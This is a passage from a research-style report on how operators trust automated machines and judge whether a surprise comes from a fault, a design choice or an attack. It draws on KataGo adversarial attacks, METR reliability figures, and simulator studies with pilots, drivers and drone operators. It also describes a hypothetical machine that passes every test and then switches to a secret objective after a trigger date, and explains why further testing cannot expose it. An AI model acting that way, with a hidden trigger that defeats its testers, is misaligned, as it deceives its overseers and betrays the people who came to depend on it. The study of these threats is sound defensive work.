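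For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training against attackers that also kept improving. It learned to beat every attacker it had met, but a new attacker that used less than 5 percent as much computing power then beat it in 81 percent of games. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to cyclic attacks.

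The defences had some effect. Attackers generally won less often when the defended programs searched further ahead. One attacker had won 97 percent of games against an undefended KataGo, and its successor won 56 percent against a defended version from May 2024 that searched much further ahead. But an operator could not leave a program to face a determined opponent if it loses more than half its games to a simple trick.

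These results make it hard to place KataGo on Devitt's curve. She plots competence as a single quantity, but KataGo is better than any human in ordinary positions and worse than an amateur in positions with a ring. An operator who trusted it for its general strength would trust it too much in the positions an attacker would try to set up.

### Average skill and the case at hand

Even when a machine has no opponent, an operator who knows its average skill can have little idea how a particular task will go. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can handle, defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reported two lengths for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic: 16 hours or more for a 50 percent success rate, and 3 hours 6 minutes for an 80 percent success rate.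 METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent therefore shortens the tasks the model can handle by a factor of at least five. High-stakes work usually needs much more than 80 percent. If success declines with task length along the S-shaped logistic curve that METR's method assumes, the same two figures imply that the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about four minutes or less. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows that a model that "can do 16 hours of work" may be reliable enough for high-stakes use only on much shorter tasks.

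An operator also can't tell from the 80 percent figure whether the model will succeed at her own three-hour task. The model might be equally likely to fail at any task of that length, or it might fail only at certain kinds, as vehicle B was late only on market days. In the second case, she would have to find out which kinds before she could assign them to people.

### Records, tests and reputations

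Operators who can't judge an action themselves have to rely on indirect evidence. The most obvious kind is a track record, but an overall record mostly reflects routine actions, so a separate record of surprises would be more useful. Each time the truck did something its operator would not have done, she could note it and check later whether it was a good choice. If 18 of 20 surprises had turned out well, she would have some reason to let the next one continue, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

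Even a good record may not apply in a new setting. Devitt points out that a system that has learned to work with one platoon may need retraining for the next, and that a system that works well with native English speakers may fail in a mixed-language group.

Independent testers can look for failures that ordinary use would seldom reveal. According to Domonoske, AlphaGo's programmers said they weren't good enough at Go to test its weaknesses themselves, so Lee's win was useful to them. In a statement after the fourth game, quoted by beSUCCESS, their side added that weaknesses are hard to find through internal evaluations alone. The KataGo results suggest a reason. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues think this is the likely source of its weakness, because an opponent that plays the same way is unlikely to expose its blind spots. Testers are most useful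 if they approach the machine differently from its makers and search for ways to make it fail instead of only sampling typical cases.

Most operators will never see the tests, so they also depend on the reputation of the people who built and checked the machine. Devitt thinks groups should make this judgment, because no one person can vouch for every part of a complex system. Her example is an unmanned ScanEagle aircraft that maps coastlines with sensors that record many wavelengths of light. One person may be able to confirm that the aircraft is in the right place and the sensors are working, but not whether the map is correct. Devitt therefore thinks operators should rely on regulators, manufacturers and the teams that run the machine, provided that these groups have earned trust in the relevant field.

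A reputation saves time because it can pass from one person to another. If the operator trusts an inspector who trusts the truck, she doesn't need to repeat the inspection. But approvals can look more independent than they are. If a regulator, a manufacturer and an army all base their approval on the same test report, she has one piece of evidence, not three. A company's good name may also come from older products. Devitt accepts that a trustworthy aircraft maker with a trustworthy regulator may still lack enough evidence that a radically new machine is safe.

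Machines can check one another too. Devitt describes wireless sensor networks in which neighbouring devices check whether a beacon is reporting its location accurately. The trucks in a convoy could check one another's locations in a similar way and warn the operator if one reported an impossible position, unless the same false signals had affected them all.

### The machine that passes every test

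Devitt's most troubling example uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two words lead to different predictions only about emeralds first examined after that date.

In 2018, Devitt imagined malevolent programmers who build a machine that behaves well until 2025 and then switches to a secret objective. Regulators test it in hundreds of real situations and thousands of simulated ones, and it passes every time. People come to depend on it, and then it betrays them. Nobody could have predicted this from its past behaviour.

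More tests of the same sort would not have helped. A sound machine and a treacherous one would both certainly pass before the date, so a pass is no evidence for either. By Bayes' rule, a tester who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the machine was sound should still give those odds after a million passes.

Only a test that might produce different results for the two machines can change those odds. Testers could set the machine's clock forward, read its code, or find out who had been able to alter it. Setting the clock forward would catch a machine triggered by a date but not one triggered by a radio message. Devitt warns that someone might activate or change a hidden objective remotely. She suggests supplementing the record with inference to the best explanation, which means asking what would account for everything known about the machine, including who made it and why.

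The truck's two hundred good deliveries are strong evidence that it can find its way to the hospital. But they are open to the same doubt, because an intruder waiting for one particular cargo would have let all two hundred arrive.

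## Whether the suspected cause of a surprise changes trust

If two trucks make the same turn onto a farm track, an operator who suspects an intruder may trust her truck less than one who suspects a worn sensor. Trust would then depend on the suspected cause as well as on what the machine does. The psychologist Michael Smithson argues that it does, and explains why. Experiments with pilots, drivers and passengers are relevant to his argument, but most of them changed the event as well as its cause.

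### Who is in control

Smithson starts with what people give up when they trust. If the operator watched the truck every second and approved every turn, she would not need to trust it. When she trusts it, she leaves it unwatched some of the time and lets it choose how to do the job, accepting more uncertainty about its methods in exchange for less uncertainty about whether the supplies will arrive.

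An intruder who takes over the truck can exploit the freedom its operator gave it. Smithson therefore separates malfunctions that start inside a machine, such as hardware and software faults, from those caused by sabotage or hacking from outside. If only internal causes are possible, the operator has to judge how well the truck works. If external causes are possible, she also has to judge how secure it is, which may have little to do with how well it drives, since a truck that steers well can have a weak password. She may also begin to doubt who is controlling it.

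Smithson says that after a malfunction, people may conclude that the machine is incompetent or that it has betrayed them. He holds that betrayal does more lasting damage, so doubt about honesty or good intent should harm trust more than doubt about performance. He cites no experiment on machines for this ranking, and it is unclear how it applies to a hacked truck. A truck can't be disloyal and the intruder promised the operator nothing, so if she feels betrayed, it will probably be by the people who left the password weak.

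The suspected cause can also affect trust when the operator doesn't feel betrayed. Suppose the truck's screen shows "normal" 95 percent of the time when the truck is sound and 20 percent of the time when a part has failed. A normal reading is then nearly five times as likely with a sound truck as with a broken one, so it is some evidence that the truck is sound. If an intruder controls the screen and makes it show "normal" every time, the reading is no longer evidence of the truck's condition. An operator who trusts the truck less after a suspected attack may have realised that she has less evidence than she thought.

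### Vague signals, conflicting signals and unknown failures

Part of Smithson's account rests on experiments about how people react to different kinds of uncertainty. The best known concern ambiguity, which means not knowing the odds. When people bet on drawing a red ball, most prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black, although they have no reason to expect fewer reds from the second. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, is not universal, and it can reverse when the chance of winning is very low.

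People dislike conflicting information even more than vague information. Suppose two forecasters both say that a convoy will take between two and four hours, while another two disagree, one saying two hours and the other four. Both pairs leave the same range of possibilities, but in experiments most people preferred vague sources that agreed over precise ones that disagreed. They also considered the disagreeing experts less trustworthy and expected worse outcomes when sources conflicted.

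Smithson thinks it plausible, but not established, that people react the same way to signals from a single machine. If they do, the truck's operator would lose more trust when the satellite fix puts the truck on the road and the wheel counter puts it on a track 800 metres away than when she sees one blurred position covering both. To protect her trust, a designer could merge the two readings into one wide circle on the map, but this would hide the disagreement that can reveal false satellite signals.

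Smithson suggests a more cautious design for machines that an operator must halt if they seem to be failing. Engineers could make the failure indicators so sensitive that at least one is likely to light up even when a malfunction is improbable. But with ten independent indicators that each give a false alarm on 2 percent of trips, the operator would see at least one false alarm on about 18 percent of trips with no malfunction, and might learn to ignore the alarms.

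People can also be uncertain about which outcomes are possible, and at least one experiment found that they dislike this. Smithson knew of no research on how it affects trust, but considers it plausible that people will trust a machine more if they believe all the ways it can fail are known. Engineers would find it much harder to make a complete list of what an inventive attacker might do than of the ways a wheel sensor might break.

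People find it hard to tell one very small risk from another, but they distinguish sharply between a small risk and none. This is a problem for makers, who cannot honestly promise a zero chance of hacking. Smithson infers that cutting a machine's failure rate from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand would barely improve trust, while cutting it to zero would improve it a great deal.

The list of possibilities can itself affect judgment. When people consider *K* possible outcomes, they tend to start by giving each a probability of 1/*K*, then adjust. Smithson applies this to a machine's good and bad outcomes, but it may also apply to causes. A screen that asked the operator to choose between "fault", "design" and "hostile interference" could pull her estimate of an attack towards one in three, even on a road where nobody has ever attacked a truck.

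### One false reading, with and without a warning

To find out whether the suspected cause of a surprise affects trust, researchers need to show people the same event and change only what they believe caused it. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) came close to this in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* They had 22 pilots fly an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator. The pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching a radio beacon. For half of them, the needle that points to the beacon swung round when they were 8 miles away, as it normally does only when an aircraft passes over the beacon. The other half had a correct needle.

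Each pilot made five flights, two of which counted for the experiment. On one, an air traffic controller warned shortly before the needle swing that the aircraft might be under cyberattack, then ruled out further radio contact. On the other, the controller gave no warning. The pilots with the false needle therefore saw the same misleading reading both with and without a reason to suspect an attack.

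After each flight, pilots rated their trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 7. Among pilots who received no warning, the average was 5.49 with a correct needle and 3.95 with a false one. The warning had no detectable effect on trust, overall or among the pilots with the false needle. On its face, this suggests that the bad reading damaged trust and that suspecting an attack did not lower it further.

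The experiment was too limited to support that conclusion. With about ten pilots in each group, it could reliably detect an effect of the warning only if the effect was at least about one standard deviation of the pilots' individual changes. Pilots who received the warning on the earlier flight may still have had an attack in mind during the later one. On the flight without a warning, pilots were given no explanation for the reading, so the experiment compared a possible attack with an unexplained reading rather than with a fault.

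The pilots with the false needle were also much more experienced, averaging about 6,060 flight hours compared with 950 for those with the correct one. This weakens the comparison between the groups, but not the comparison between the same pilots' warned and unwarned flights.

Trust and performance did not follow the same pattern. Six of the ten pilots with a false needle turned too early when they had no warning, apparently because they believed they had passed the beacon, compared with three of ten when warned. These numbers are too small to show that the warning helped, but a pilot can use an instrument better without trusting it more.

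A warning could also do harm when nothing was wrong. Among pilots with a correct needle, it raised the average workload rating from 24 to 37 out of 100. In the 25 seconds Gontar and colleagues analysed, the share of looking time these pilots spent on basic flying instruments fell from about 60 to 39 percent. Three of the eleven then turned at the wrong point, while none had done so without a warning. The false alarm hardly changed their trust ratings, so a researcher who measured only trust would have missed most of the harm.

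Smithson expects mistaken suspicion to cause another problem. People who distrust someone often feel entitled to withhold information from them or deceive them, and he thinks they may find this easier to justify with a machine. If a truck had only a worn sensor but its operator believed an intruder controlled it, she might stop sending it the positions of other vehicles, which it needed.

### Attacks that leave the driving unharmed

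*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared an attack with an ordinary failure. In a simulator at Coventry University, 37 people completed three 12-minute trips in a car that could drive itself on the motorway. They worked on a paper word search while it drove and could take over at any time. One trip was uneventful. On another, the turn signals failed to appear on the car's screens as it overtook. On the third, a ransom message addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. The team developed these situations from a threat analysis of in-car displays, according to an earlier account of the experiment, *How system failures and ransomwares affect drivers' trust and attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022).

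The car drove equally well on all three trips, and scores on a questionnaire about trust in the situation did not differ significantly between them. Nobody took over on the uneventful trip. Six people took over after the turn signals failed and nine did after the ransom message, a difference that was not statistically significant. But significantly fewer drivers went back to their word search after the ransom message (24) than after the signal failure (32).

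Payre and colleagues conclude that the ransom message damaged trust more than the signal failure did. The word-search result gives this some support, but the two events differed in how noticeable they were as well as in their cause. A ransom message with the driver's name on it is very hard to miss. Of the six people who took over after the signal failure, only one reported noticing that the signals were missing. Drivers who hadn't noticed a failure had no reason to stop their puzzle. A fairer test would compare the ransom message with an equally conspicuous message that the screen was broken.

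The experiment shows that an attack can be dangerous even if it doesn't affect how the car drives. One participant saw the ransom message, took over from a car that had been driving safely, and crashed about four seconds after the message appeared.

Passengers in another Coventry simulator reacted more strongly. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people three rides in a simulated driverless taxi along a five-mile city route. On one ride, nothing went wrong. On another, the taxi changed its route without authorisation and without telling the passenger. On the third, the passenger's tablet froze and showed a message demanding payment to resume the trip.

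Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.42 after the normal ride, 2.79 after the route change and 2.62 after the ransom message. Trust was significantly lower after either attack than after the normal ride, but did not differ significantly between the two attacks. (The paper gives two test statistics for trust, 31.74 in the text and 60.53 in a table, but either would be highly significant.) Safety ratings did differ between the attacks, averaging 3.78 for the normal ride, 2.64 for the route change and 2.29 for the ransom message. So did willingness to use the service again, which averaged 2.98, 2.21 and 1.92 in the same order.

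The route change closely resembles the supply truck's turn onto the farm track. Alam and colleagues classify it as an attack, but a passenger who wasn't told about it could have blamed roadworks, a software error or a hacker. It still reduced trust about four-fifths as much as an explicit ransom demand did. Alam and colleagues suggest that once an incident has violated trust, a more severe one does little further damage. An unexplained detour may also worry people whatever its cause. Because no ride included an innocent detour or an admitted fault, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The sample may not be typical of taxi passengers, since 80 percent had a master's degree or a doctorate.

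The two Coventry experiments used versions of the same questionnaire and similar ransom messages, but trust fell clearly only in the taxi. One possible reason is that the drivers had more control than the taxi passengers. The drivers could take the wheel or postpone the ransom with a tap, and the message threatened their data, whereas the passengers had no wheel in front of them and the message threatened the journey itself. Payre and colleagues cite work by Seet and colleagues (2020) suggesting that malfunctions harm trust only if they make it harder for the driver to prevent a bad outcome. If so, a stop button may do more for an operator's trust than a reassuring explanation of the fault. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether control explains the result.

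### The machine, the company and other machines

An operator who believes that somebody has attacked her truck may lose trust in the truck, its makers or every truck like it. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, a 2026 paper led from Cardiff University, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues measured several of these kinds of trust separately. In their first experiment, 163 people in Britain watched an animated journey from inside a self-driving car. The car met a bus five times and either overtook it or waited behind it. At the fifth meeting, the dashboard flashed and behaved strangely, and a warning sounded. Participants then learned that this was a cyberattack.

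Their average trust in the car fell from 80 out of 100 before the journey to 34 by the end, and their trust in the company fell from 70 to 33. In a second pair of experiments, trust in the car fell by similar amounts, from 76 to 32 among 155 people in Britain and from 66 to 36 among 155 people in Japan.

These are very large drops, but they don't show how much the word "cyberattack" contributed. All participants saw the dashboard misbehave and heard the same explanation before rating their trust. The researchers also excluded people who failed a question about what had happened on the screen. If another group had seen the same animation but been told that a loose cable was responsible, its ratings might have fallen by 10 points or by 45.

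Trust in self-driving cars in general changed much less. In the first experiment, average willingness to use any self-driving car fell from 50 to 43, while trust in them rose from 37 to 41. People seem to have treated the attack mostly as a problem with one car and one company. However, they had only watched an animation, and a real attack might change their minds about the whole technology.

In the pilots' experiment, trust was less specific. The simulated attackers had tampered with the radio beacon on the ground, not the aircraft, yet pilots with the false needle gave lower ratings for trust in the aircraft's systems. The controller's warning, which referred to the aircraft, would have encouraged the same mistake. The pilots told Gontar and colleagues that they would have liked to know which components the attack had affected. An operator with that information could stop relying on one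 instrument and keep using the others.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

None of these experiments kept the machine's behaviour the same and varied only whether people blamed a fault, the design or an attack. In the pilots' experiment, the false reading stayed the same but was never described as a fault. The Coventry drivers saw different things on their screens, the taxi passengers experienced different events, and everyone in the Cardiff-led experiments received the same diagnosis.

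A cleaner test could use the supply truck. Every participant would watch the same truck leave the road, see the same screen readings, and rate their trust before learning how the trip ended. Researchers would then randomly assign each participant to be told that the cause was a worn sensor, a planning rule that avoids closed bridges, or false satellite signals, or that nobody yet knew the cause. The same engineer should deliver all four messages, at about the same length and with the same confidence.

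Participants would rate their trust in the truck's navigation, the rest of the truck and its makers. They would also decide whether to let the truck continue, with some of their payment at stake, because earlier experiments have found that people's choices don't always match their trust ratings. Smithson notes at least one study in which errors reduced trust without changing people's decisions about whether to let the machine act.

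This design would show whether the cause changes trust, but not why. People might trust the hacked truck less because they resent the deception, or because they expect more trouble from it. To separate these explanations, the researchers could tell half of each group that engineers put the chance of another wrong turn at one in a hundred. If participants believed this and still trusted the hacked truck less than the faulty one, expectations about its driving could not easily explain the difference.

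The experiment would need far more people than the simulator studies had. Final trust ratings in the first Cardiff-led experiment had a standard deviation of about 28 points, so researchers would need about 190 people per message for an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point difference between two messages. That is roughly 770 people for the four messages, and more to test the engineers' estimate as well. Researchers could reach this number by showing people an animation online, then run a smaller experiment to check whether trained operators react in the same way.

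### Recovery after a fault and after an attack

Much of the research on repairing trust concerns people and companies. Smithson reports that explanations and apologies can help, but generally only if the offender also makes amends or takes steps to prevent a repeat. Tomlinson and colleagues found that apologies work better when they come quickly and when the offender accepts responsibility instead of blaming others. Offences against integrity may be an exception, because someone who can credibly deny responsibility may do better than someone who admits dishonesty.

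This suggests that the cause of a surprise might affect what a machine's makers should say. If a sensor failed, the maker can admit the fault and replace the part. After an attack, the maker can truthfully blame someone else, but the operator may still want to know why the attack succeeded. Smithson leaves open whether a machine's apology would have any effect. He thinks apologies and reparations may make more sense coming from the machine's designers or producers.

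The Cardiff-led experiments partly support him. After learning of the attack, half the participants read that the company had contained it, reported it to the authorities, told its customers promptly and offered compensation. The others read that it had done none of these things. In the first experiment, final trust in the company averaged about 48 out of 100 after the good response and 18 after the bad one. Final trust in the car averaged about 43 and 25. The response therefore affected trust in the company more than trust in the car, as one would expect if people hold the company responsible for what happened.

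The good response combined competence (containing the attack) with honesty (telling customers about it), so the experiments can't show which mattered more or test Smithson's claim that doubts about honesty do more harm. People had more trust after a good response than after a bad one, but the experiments don't show that trust rose again over time. Even after the good response, people trusted the car about half as much as they had before the journey.

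The cybersecurity rating that participants saw before the attack had less effect. A review gave the car 0.8, 3 or 4.8 stars out of 5 for cybersecurity. In the first experiment, where many people didn't understand what "cyber" meant, the rating made no significant difference to final trust. The later experiments defined the term, and immediately after the attack, participants rated the car with the best security about 6 points higher than the one with the worst. British participants who had seen the lowest rating ended with a trust score of 17 for the company, compared with 37 for Japanese participants who had seen the same rating.

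Marcinkiewicz and colleagues also describe a simulator study by Lim and colleagues (2024) that followed drivers for longer. Trust fell sharply after a cyberattack and recovered only partly, even after the car returned to driving without errors. Trust also tends to fall quickly and return slowly after ordinary failures, so this pattern alone doesn't show that attacks do more lasting damage. A direct comparison would have to follow people through the same number of error-free trips after a fault and after an attack.

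An operator has good reason to recover her trust more slowly after an attack than after a mechanical fault. Suppose mechanics replace a worn sensor in her truck. There is a one in five chance that the repair has failed, and a truck with a failed repair would go wrong on half its trips. After five clean trips, the chance that the truck is still faulty is below 1 percent. If technicians have instead tried to remove an intruder, clean trips are much weaker evidence that they succeeded, because an intruder who still had access could be waiting for a particular cargo. To justify more trust, somebody would have to find how the intruder got in, close that route and check the truck's software against a clean copy.

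## How well operators can tell a fault from a design choice or an attack

An operator needs to know what caused a machine's surprising behavior to respond properly, even if the cause doesn't change how much she trusts the machine. Several experiments have put people in charge of machines under attack and recorded what they noticed and did. Most of these experiments tested whether people could tell that something was wrong, which is easier than working out why.

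### What makes an operator suspicious

Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, drew on research in fields from psychology to management to define suspicion in people who use automation. They define it as a temporary state rather than a general tendency to suspect others. People are in this state only when they are uncertain, are searching for explanations and think someone may intend harm, all at the same time.

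An operator who knows her truck has bad brakes distrusts it, but she isn't suspicious, because she already knows the cause and has nobody to blame. If the truck makes a turn she can't explain and she is considering only sensor faults, she is puzzled. She becomes suspicious when she starts to think somebody may have caused the turn on purpose.

Bobko and colleagues also conclude that trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it. If so, an operator with a long record of good deliveries may be among the last to suspect an attack. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, found a hint of this problem when they asked 30 student pilots about GPS before exposing them to false signals. Average confidence in GPS was 4.78 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the most qualified students tended to be the most confident,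 though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Students who rated their own understanding of GPS risks higher were also more confident in GPS. That correlation may partly reflect how generously each student uses a rating scale, but people can also know that attacks happen without expecting one.

*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) summarises a series of experiments on what triggers suspicion, sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. For people searching the web, the planned cues included a flashing screen, a slow connection, websites in stilted English, changes in the room's lighting and screams from a nearby hall. In another experiment, researchers slipped a saboteur into a group of players after the first session.

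Such cues can make people suspicious without being good evidence of an attack. Connections often slow down for innocent reasons, and a careful attacker would avoid making the screen flash. If someone feeds the truck false satellite signals, the operator may notice nothing odd until it turns.

People also pick up suspicion from one another. In one of the Air Force experiments, participants watched videos of students explaining their test scores, without knowing which students had cheated. They were more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, particularly if the researchers had told someone in the group to voice suspicion. Two operators who both suspect an attack may therefore be repeating one person's guess.

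Suspicion may also fade. In preliminary results from another experiment, with 370 participants, it rose, levelled off and then fell. An operator could relax an hour after the truck's strange turn even though nobody had found the cause.

### Thirty-two officers and an unmanned vehicle

The most direct test of the theory on a military machine used Sentinel, an automated monitor developed at the University of Virginia. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, describes Sentinel as a dedicated security system connected to the machine it protects. It collects information from the machine and looks for illogical behaviour.

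Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios of Unmanned Ground Vehicle Operation*, put 32 Air Force officers through simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. In some of the eight scenarios, the alert system, Sentinel, missed an attack, and in others it gave a false alarm. Gay and colleagues scored each officer-machine team on how desirable the officer's decision was and how long it took.

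False alerts caused little trouble, and 95.3 percent of the responses to them were highly desirable. An alert alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but an attack combined with an alert did. In his doctoral thesis, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay suggests that an alert prompts people to look for more information, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. On this account, officers who received a false alert checked for other signs of a problem, found none and carried on.

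Attacks were harder to handle when Sentinel gave no alert. The officers still noticed something, since they became more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and disagreed more about what to do. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2 percent of these responses as less desirable and counted 21.9 percent as over-reliance. These percentages are consistent with 11 and 14 of 64 responses, or two missions per officer.

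Across the experiment, greater suspicion had a statistically significant correlation with worse team performance. This doesn't establish that suspicion makes operators worse at their job.

Part of it may come from the scoring. Suspicion includes searching for an explanation, which takes time, and the performance score penalised slow responses. Gay's thesis raises the possibility that suspicion is related to performance through response time. (It reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which read literally would mean that suspicious officers were faster. Since it also links response time directly to performance, Gay may have given quicker responses higher time scores.)

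The missions themselves may also explain some of the correlation. An attack without an alert makes officers suspicious and is hard to deal with, so suspicion and poor responses would occur together even if suspicion helped. An invented example with roughly the same success rates shows how. Suppose that officers respond well in 95 of 100 easy missions and 61 of 100 hard ones:

| | Suspicious officers who respond well | Unsuspicious officers who respond well |
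|---|---|---|
| Easy missions | 10 of 10 (100%) | 85 of 90 (94%) |
| Hard missions | 49 of 70 (70%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All missions | 59 of 80 (74%) | 97 of 120 (81%) |

Suspicious officers do better in both kinds of mission, yet they do worse overall because most of them are in the hard missions.

The correlation does show that the officers' suspicion didn't reliably lead them to quick, good decisions. To find out whether suspicion helped or hurt, researchers would have to make randomly chosen officers suspicious, for instance through a briefing, and then give everyone the same mission.

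*Human-Machine Team Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 University of Virginia report, describes a later experiment on recovering from attacks. In simulated drone missions, pilots chose among ways to restore a system after an attack, weighing the quality of each solution against the time it would take. The report recommends simulator training, partly to help operators stay suitably suspicious when no alert has arrived and avoid blindly following a system's recommendations when these conflict with the mission.

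### Checking a drone's position by eye

An operator who suspects false satellite signals can check the position on her map against something the signals don't affect. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this with 36 people who supervised several simulated drones at once. The map showed where each drone's navigation system placed it, while the drone's camera showed the ground beneath its true position. If the two didn't match, the operator could conclude the reported position was wrong.

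Participants made 641 of these comparisons. They relied on the pattern of the roads in 59.3 percent of them, and were wrong in 15.0 percent of those cases. They were wrong slightly more often when they used terrain, such as a coastline (20.4 percent), or landmarks (19.3 percent). In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) also modelled the sequence of steps that operators took. They found two dominant strategies, with no significant difference in how often each led to correct detection.

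A message warned participants when a particular drone might be under attack, so they knew when to look. About half of these messages were false alarms. Participants correctly recognised 78 percent of the real attacks and 84 percent of the false alarms after only a tutorial and a practice session. Even so, twelve of them lost at least one drone to an attacker.

Those who spent longer on the checks tended to get fewer right. This may be because people look longer at places that are hard to recognise. As with the ground vehicle, the result doesn't mean that looking longer causes mistakes.

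The results may overstate how well operators would do on a real mission. The simulated attacks turned each drone at least 30 degrees off its heading, whereas Elfar and colleagues were particularly concerned about attackers who introduce small deviations that build up slowly. Participants also never had to notice an attack unprompted.

How often operators are right when they decide that a drone is under attack also depends on the share of alerts that are real. In the experiment, eight in fifteen alerts were real, and about 85 percent of those decisions were right. If only one alert in fifty were real and participants were just as good at checking, about 9 percent of those decisions would be right, because there would be many more false alarms to misjudge.

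A mismatch between map and camera also isn't enough to identify its cause, because either a broken receiver or false signals could put a drone in the wrong place on the map. The participants could ignore this ambiguity because the only possible answers were an attack and a false alarm.

Elfar and colleagues used their results to plan routes and time checks so that operators would look when a discrepancy was likely to be visible, without checking too often. For the supply truck, this might mean asking the operator to compare the camera view with the map at a distinctive junction instead of on a stretch of identical fields.

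### Pilots who switch off the instrument

Airline pilots train extensively to handle faults. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) examined whether that training would help them during a cyberattack. They recruited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 for a series of simulator flights. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not what kind to expect or when they would happen.

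One attack set off the alarm that warns pilots to pull up because they are approaching the ground too fast. It sounded about 500 feet above the ground, as they were coming in to land. Twenty pilots abandoned the landing, and many of them said that the procedure made this automatic. The other ten landed, seven of whom had recognised the alarm as false. On the second approach, eleven of the twenty who had abandoned the first switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one abandoned the landing again before switching the system off.

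Five of the pilots who ignored the first alarm said they could do so because the weather was good. They could see the ground through the window, and the attacker could not change that view. In cloud, the same pilots would have had much less reason to dismiss the alarm.

Another attack made the collision-avoidance system detect aircraft that didn't exist and order the pilot to climb or descend. With one exception, pilots obeyed these orders for as long as the system gave them. On average, they followed more than four orders before switching the system to a mode that only warns of traffic. Eleven pilots eventually turned it off, and two flew back to the airport they had left.

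Obeying the first order was sensible whatever its cause. A pilot has seconds to respond, and ignoring an order prompted by a real aircraft could kill everyone on board. After several orders with no aircraft in sight, the case for obeying weakens, because each steep climb or descent takes up the pilot's attention and may bring the aircraft closer to real traffic.

The attack on the landing system was subtler. A false radio beam guided the aircraft towards a point about two kilometres too far along the runway, which put it 107 metres too high. Charts showed the correct height at each distance, and four lights beside the runway would all show white if the aircraft was too high. Four pilots landed on the first approach, and the other 26 broke it off.

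The pilots were therefore good at recognising that an instrument was wrong. Smith and colleagues did not ask them whether a fault or an attacker was responsible, and many of the pilots' actions would have suited either. Switching off an instrument that has failed at random removes a distraction, but if an attacker is responsible, it may give him what he wants, since the crew will get no warning from that system when the danger is real. The land around the simulated airport was fairly flat, so losing the ground alarm mattered less than it would have in mountains.

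An attacker can also imitate a fault. In one of the flights that Durieux and colleagues designed, the student pilots' speed reading fell to zero soon after take-off. The researchers expected some students to conclude that the engine had failed. A student who then added power might fly too fast, and could find the real problem only by confirming that the engine was working normally. The example is somewhat artificial because a light aircraft normally measures airspeed from air pressure, which false GPS signals alone would not affect. But an attacker who could alter the reading by other means might lead a pilot to follow the procedure for an emergency that wasn't happening.

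### A model for floodgates

Dutch floodgate operators face a similar problem when a sensor reports the wrong water level. Closing a gate unnecessarily can delay cargo ships, and opening one at the wrong time can cause a flood. Operators need to know whether the error comes from a fault or an attack, because a new sensor would fix a fault but wouldn't keep an attacker out.

To help operators tell whether a wrong sensor reading comes from an attack or a technical failure, researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and evidence with a probability attached to each link. The top layer contains conditions that exist before anything goes wrong, such as easy physical access to the sensor or poor maintenance. The middle layer contains the two possible causes, attack and technical failure. The bottom layer contains the results of tests an operator can run afterwards, such as whether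 cleaning the sensor improves the readings.

The researchers had no usable records of past attacks, so they relied on experts in the safety and security of such systems. After they had grouped the experts' suggestions, eight conditions fed directly into the middle layer. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, far too many for anyone to estimate one by one. The researchers reduced the task to nine numbers by assuming that each condition acts independently:

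P(attack) = [1 − (1 − *v*₀)(1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…] × (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…

Each *v* is the probability that a condition favouring an attack, such as easy access, would be enough to make an attack the cause. The term *v*₀ covers unlisted causes. Each *d* is the probability that a condition favouring a failure, such as poor maintenance, would cancel the conclusion that an attack was the cause. Absent conditions drop out of the formula.

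For example, if *v*₀ is 0.05, easy access counts for 0.4 and the lack of any check on the sensor's data counts for 0.3, the probability of an attack is 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 60 percent. If the sensor is also badly maintained and this counts for 0.5, the probability falls to 30 percent because poor maintenance is another good explanation for a wrong reading, not because it deters attackers.

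The researchers illustrated the model with two imaginary cases. In the first, strangers couldn't easily reach the sensor, its cable had deteriorated, and the sensor gave correct readings after cleaning, so the model indicated that a failure was more likely. In the second, the sensor was accessible and well maintained, and another sensor gave wrong readings too, so the model indicated that an attack was more likely.

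Nobody has tested the model on a real floodgate. Its probabilities are averages of ten experts' estimates for one type of gate under one level of threat, so another country or industry would need its own. The model also has no category for design choices. If the sensor's software averaged the water level over an hour, it would give a wrong reading during a sudden surge without any breakdown or attack. The operator would have to classify this as a breakdown or an attack, and either would lead to the wrong repair.

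The model is still useful as a list of questions, particularly about conditions that people can check before anything goes wrong. An army could record which trucks have old software or have stood unguarded overnight, and give the operator that information with the alarm.

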